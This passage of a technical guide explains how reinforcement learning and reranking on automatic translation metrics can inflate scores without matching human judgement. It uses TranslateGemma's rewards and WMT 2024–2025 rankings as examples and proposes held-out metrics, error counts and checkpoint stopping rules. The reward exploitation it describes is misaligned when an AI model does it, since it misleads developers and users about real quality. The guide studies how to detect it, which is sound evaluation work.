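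This example fits a broader pattern in which choosing translations with MetricX lowered the fluency penalty for Chinese user reviews from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy penalty from 1.23 to 2.36. MetricX compared each candidate with the other candidates and not with the source, so a mistake that many candidates shared could still score well. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that metrics used to help mainly by making the output more fluent, and that modern systems are already too fluent to gain much from this. This might explain why earlier studies found that people preferred MBR output.

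The study tested only one translation system, with one rater per translation, and it covered choosing among candidates, not changing the system's parameters. Human raters have preferred several systems tuned with metrics, including the one tuned with CPO, so metric bias doesn't cancel every gain. But the bias does make the size of a gain on related metrics unreliable.

### TranslateGemma's five rewards

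Google's TranslateGemma, released in January 2026, shows the problem in a large tuning project that included a human evaluation. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* describes two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning of Gemma 3, mostly on translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team used MetricX to select source texts, keeping those where a second sample improved most on the greedy translation. Gemini then generated 128 candidate translations of each source, and the team used MetricX-24-QE to pick the best.

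The second stage is reinforcement learning with five rewards:

| Reward | What it measures | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-QE | 5 minus the predicted MQM penalty | Whole translation |
| Gemma-AutoMQM-QE | Errors, with the standard MQM weights | Marked words |
| chrF, doubled | Shared characters with a mostly machine-written reference | Whole translation |
| Naturalness judge | Wording that a native speaker would not use | Marked words |
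| General reward model | Reasoning, following instructions and other abilities | Whole output |

The AutoMQM model is a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The naturalness judge is the starting model, prompted to ignore awkward wording that comes from the source. The team doubled chrF to bring it close to the scale of the other rewards.

To combine the rewards, the team computes an advantage from the sentence-level rewards and gives it to every token. It then adds each token's own advantage and normalises the sums across the batch. Suppose translation B, "Store the opened bottle in the freezer and use it up within 14 days," has a sentence-level advantage of +0.5, and the AutoMQM model contributes −5 for "freezer" and 0 for the other words. Before normalisation, "freezer" has −4.5 and every other word has +0.5. The update can then make the wrong word less likely and the others more likely.

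### What human raters found in TranslateGemma

On the automatic test, which covers 55 language pairs, the 27-billion-parameter model's MetricX penalty fell from 4.04 to 3.09, with a drop in every pair. Its COMET-22 score rose from 83.1 to 84.4. MetricX had already been used to select the source texts and their translations, and as a reward, so the 24% drop in its penalty is weak evidence that the translations are better. COMET-22 was not used as a reward, but it is related to MetricX through its training data.

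Professional translators then marked MQM errors in ten language pairs, using news, social media and literary texts from WMT 2025. The same rater judged all three systems' translations of a given document. Errors carry penalties, so lower scores are better.

| | Gemma 3, 27B | TranslateGemma, 27B | TranslateGemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
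| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | 15.8 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | 15.7 |

The larger TranslateGemma did better than Gemma 3 in seven language pairs, about the same in the two with German as the target, and worse for Japanese–English. Its average penalty over the ten pairs was 5.85, 9% lower than Gemma 3's 6.43. The translators found no improvement for English–German, although the MetricX error score had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19.

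The automatic metrics and the translators disagreed more clearly about the smaller TranslateGemma. It beat the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both metrics, with a MetricX penalty of 3.60 against 4.04 and a COMET-22 score of 83.5 against 83.1. But the translators gave it a higher penalty than Gemma 3 in seven of the ten language pairs, the same penalty in one and a lower penalty in two. The human and automatic tests used different texts and languages, which may explain part of the disagreement.

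The Japanese–English result came from mistranslated names, while other kinds of error became less common. An average score would have hidden this cause.

The human evaluation is good evidence that the finished 27-billion-parameter model translates better than Gemma 3 in most of these language pairs. It can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the translators did not rate a version that had only gone through the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. For the same reason, it isn't clear which stage caused the errors in names.

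### Automatic and human rankings at WMT

WMT ranks the same translation systems with automatic metrics and with human raters. In 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. According to Pombal and colleagues, that year's automatic ranking used MetricX and CometKiwi. Leaving out COMET itself was therefore not enough to keep the ranking from overestimating the system.

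Before the 2025 human results were ready, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores might favour systems that rerank with metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) contains the full results. The automatic ranking combined xCOMET, MetricX, CometKiwi and two language models with the GEMBA prompt. The best system received 1, and weaker systems received higher numbers.

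Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system tuned by GRPO on xCOMET and on GEMBA scores from DeepSeek-V3, ranked first in the automatic evaluation for 15 of the 16 language pairs. That ranking used metrics closely related to both of the system's rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation. The table compares the two systems on some of the language pairs that human raters scored from 0 to 100.

| | Shy-hunyuan-MT, automatic | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic | Human |
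|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 88.2 | 4.0 | 83.8 |
| English–Italian | 1.0 | 78.7 | 4.4 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 1.0 | 87.1 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 79.9 | 2.5 | 85.8 |
| English–Estonian | 1.0 | 70.3 | 2.5 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 63.2 | 1.8 | 77.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 60.6 |

In every language pair except English–Italian and English–Korean, at least one other system or human translation scored significantly higher than Shy-hunyuan-MT. It was still the best entry in ten pairs among the openly available systems with at most 20 billion parameters. The metrics exaggerated its quality, but people also rated its translations highly for a system of its size. WMT did not test a version without GRPO, so the ranking doesn't show whether the tuning helped.

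Egyptian Arabic is an extreme case because many systems wrote standard Arabic instead. Human raters gave each of the four systems with the best automatic ranks less than 4 out of 100, but gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which had an automatic rank of 6.7. Systems can write the wrong variety of Arabic even without metric-based tuning.

For 2026, WMT planned to drop the automatic filter and have people evaluate every submitted system except obvious outliers. Raters would compare translations with each other instead of rating each one alone, and they would see translations from weaker systems less and less often as results came in. The findings paper's subtitle in Machine Translate's conference programme, "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", refers to this design.

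Comparing candidate translations can also help to choose the output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that compares candidates in a round-robin vote. Its choices correlated with human judgements much better than those of standard metric-based decoding. Using the same judge to choose translations and evaluate them would still bias the results, so the final evaluation needs a different judge.

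### Held-out metrics and simple checks

Before tuning starts, a developer can set aside source texts for the final evaluation that will not be used for training or for choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the system). The developer can also save translations of these texts by the original system and by the version with supervised fine-tuning only. The second set lets the developer measure what the reward added, which was not possible in the TranslateGemma evaluation.

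The test texts should be hard enough to separate good systems. For WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used a model that predicts translation quality from the source alone and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. The test texts should also resemble those the system will translate. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026), metrics reached an agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 on texts about chemistry, a field missing from their training data, while human annotators reached 0.96.

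At least three kinds of automatic score are useful:

- an overlap measure such as chrF
- a trained metric from a different family than the reward
- a language-model judge that neither scored candidates nor labelled training data

The tuned system is probably better if all the metrics improve, but the gain is suspect if only the reward and closely related metrics do. A fall in chrF alone is weaker evidence of a problem, since a good paraphrase also lowers it.

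The next check is to count errors by type, using human annotators or a separate error-marking program. For the leaflet, the types would include wrong names, numbers and negations, as well as omissions and additions. The counts have to be large enough to interpret, because a rise from four wrong names to eight could easily be chance, but a rise from 40 to 80 almost certainly isn't.

Language checks also need care, because the program can misidentify a language. At WMT 2025, Kocmi and colleagues ran a language-identification program on every system's output and examined any system with more than 10% of its translations flagged as being in the wrong language. The program mistook many Serbian translations in Latin script for Croatian or Bosnian, but recognised them once they were in Cyrillic. It also found a real fault in the Marathi translations, some of which were partly or mostly Hindi. A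 separate script check can catch the wrong alphabet, though a few Latin letters are normal in Cyrillic text, in brand names and web addresses.

Copying is easy to measure as the share of the translation's four-word sequences that also occur in the source. Quality scores detect it less directly. In a controlled test by Kocmi and colleagues, CometKiwi gave reference translations an average of 0.55 and untranslated sources 0.23, so it did not reward copying everything. But a text with its first half copied and its second half translated scored 0.38. A translation with half the text missing scored about the same, so the score doesn't show which fault occurred.

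The developer can check length by comparing the ratio of translation length to source length before and after tuning. The whole distribution matters, because a few empty outputs and a few very long ones can leave the average unchanged.

### Comparing the versions with human raters

Human raters should see the translations in random order, with the surrounding document, and without knowing which system produced each one. The same person should judge both translations of a source. If raters mark errors as well as giving a rating, the error counts by type can be repeated.

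Suppose the difference between the ratings of the two versions of a source's translation has a standard deviation of 20 points on the 0–100 scale. Detecting a true improvement of 2 points with 80% probability then takes about 780 sources. At 34 seconds per segment, rating both versions would take about 15 hours. Because the ratings come in pairs, the significance test should be paired, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that WMT used in 2025.

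Careful annotation matters, and so does the number of ratings. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares human evaluation protocols on the same eight systems. WMT's ESA ratings separated the systems into two groups, one of which held seven of them. The paper's own ESA ratings gave six groups, and its new protocol, RATE, gave seven. So if ratings show no difference between two checkpoints, they may be too rough to detect one. But more groups don't prove that ratings are more accurate, because a consistent preference for one style would also separate systems.

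Metric scores can reduce the number of human ratings without replacing them. Gao and colleagues use this estimate of the quality difference between two systems:

$$\hat\delta = \lambda\,\bar F_{\text{unrated}} + \big(\bar Y_{\text{rated}} - \lambda\,\bar F_{\text{rated}}\big)$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the average difference in human ratings and $\bar F$ is the average difference in metric scores. "Rated" sources have both human ratings and metric scores, while "unrated" sources have only metric scores. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the metric differences follow the human ones.

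Suppose people rate 200 sources and find the tuned system 0.5 points better. The metric puts it 2.4 points ahead on those sources and 2.0 points ahead on 5,000 others. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is $0.5 \times 2.0 + (0.5 - 0.5 \times 2.4) = 0.3$. This is below 0.5 because the metric's lead is larger on the 200 rated sources than on the others, which suggests that the rated sources slightly favoured the tuned system. If the metric gave the tuned system the same undeserved bonus on every source, the bonus would cancel out.

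For a fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased, provided the rated sources are a random sample of the whole set. WMT 2025 instead gave its raters the half of the sources on which systems' translations differed most, which separates systems well but would violate this condition. Interference can make the metric less useful, because a weaker correlation with human differences saves fewer ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the number of sources that need rating would fall only from 780 to about 590.

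### When to stop or go back

The developer should fix the stopping rules before seeing any results. For the leaflet translator, tuning might pause if chrF falls more than 2 points below its best value while the reward keeps rising, or if more than 1% of the output is in the wrong language. Human raters would then compare the latest checkpoint with earlier ones. The figures here are invented:

| Update steps | Reward | chrF | Separate judge | Wrong language | Human rating |
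|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 58.0 | 80 | 0.2% | 81 |
| 500 | 0.82 | 58.6 | 83 | 0.2% | 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 58.1 | 84 | 0.3% | 85 |
| 1,500 | 0.86 | 55.9 | 84 | 0.9% | 83 |

The run pauses at step 1,500 because chrF has fallen. Good paraphrases could have caused the drop, and the separate judge's scores show no problem, but the human rating has fallen too. The best checkpoint is therefore at step 500 or step 1,000. If the human ratings don't reliably distinguish the two, the earlier one is safer because it has had less training in which to exploit the reward.

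Picking the checkpoint with the highest human rating also exaggerates the improvement. If five checkpoints were equally good and each average rating had an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest-rated one would still look about 1.2 points better than the average checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint therefore needs one more comparison with the original system, on new source texts.

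If the chosen checkpoint makes dangerous errors, such as dropping "not" from medical instructions, more often than the original system, the developer should reject it even if its average rating is higher. Resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward would probably bring the errors back, so the developer first has to change the reward, for example by adding a check for missing negations.
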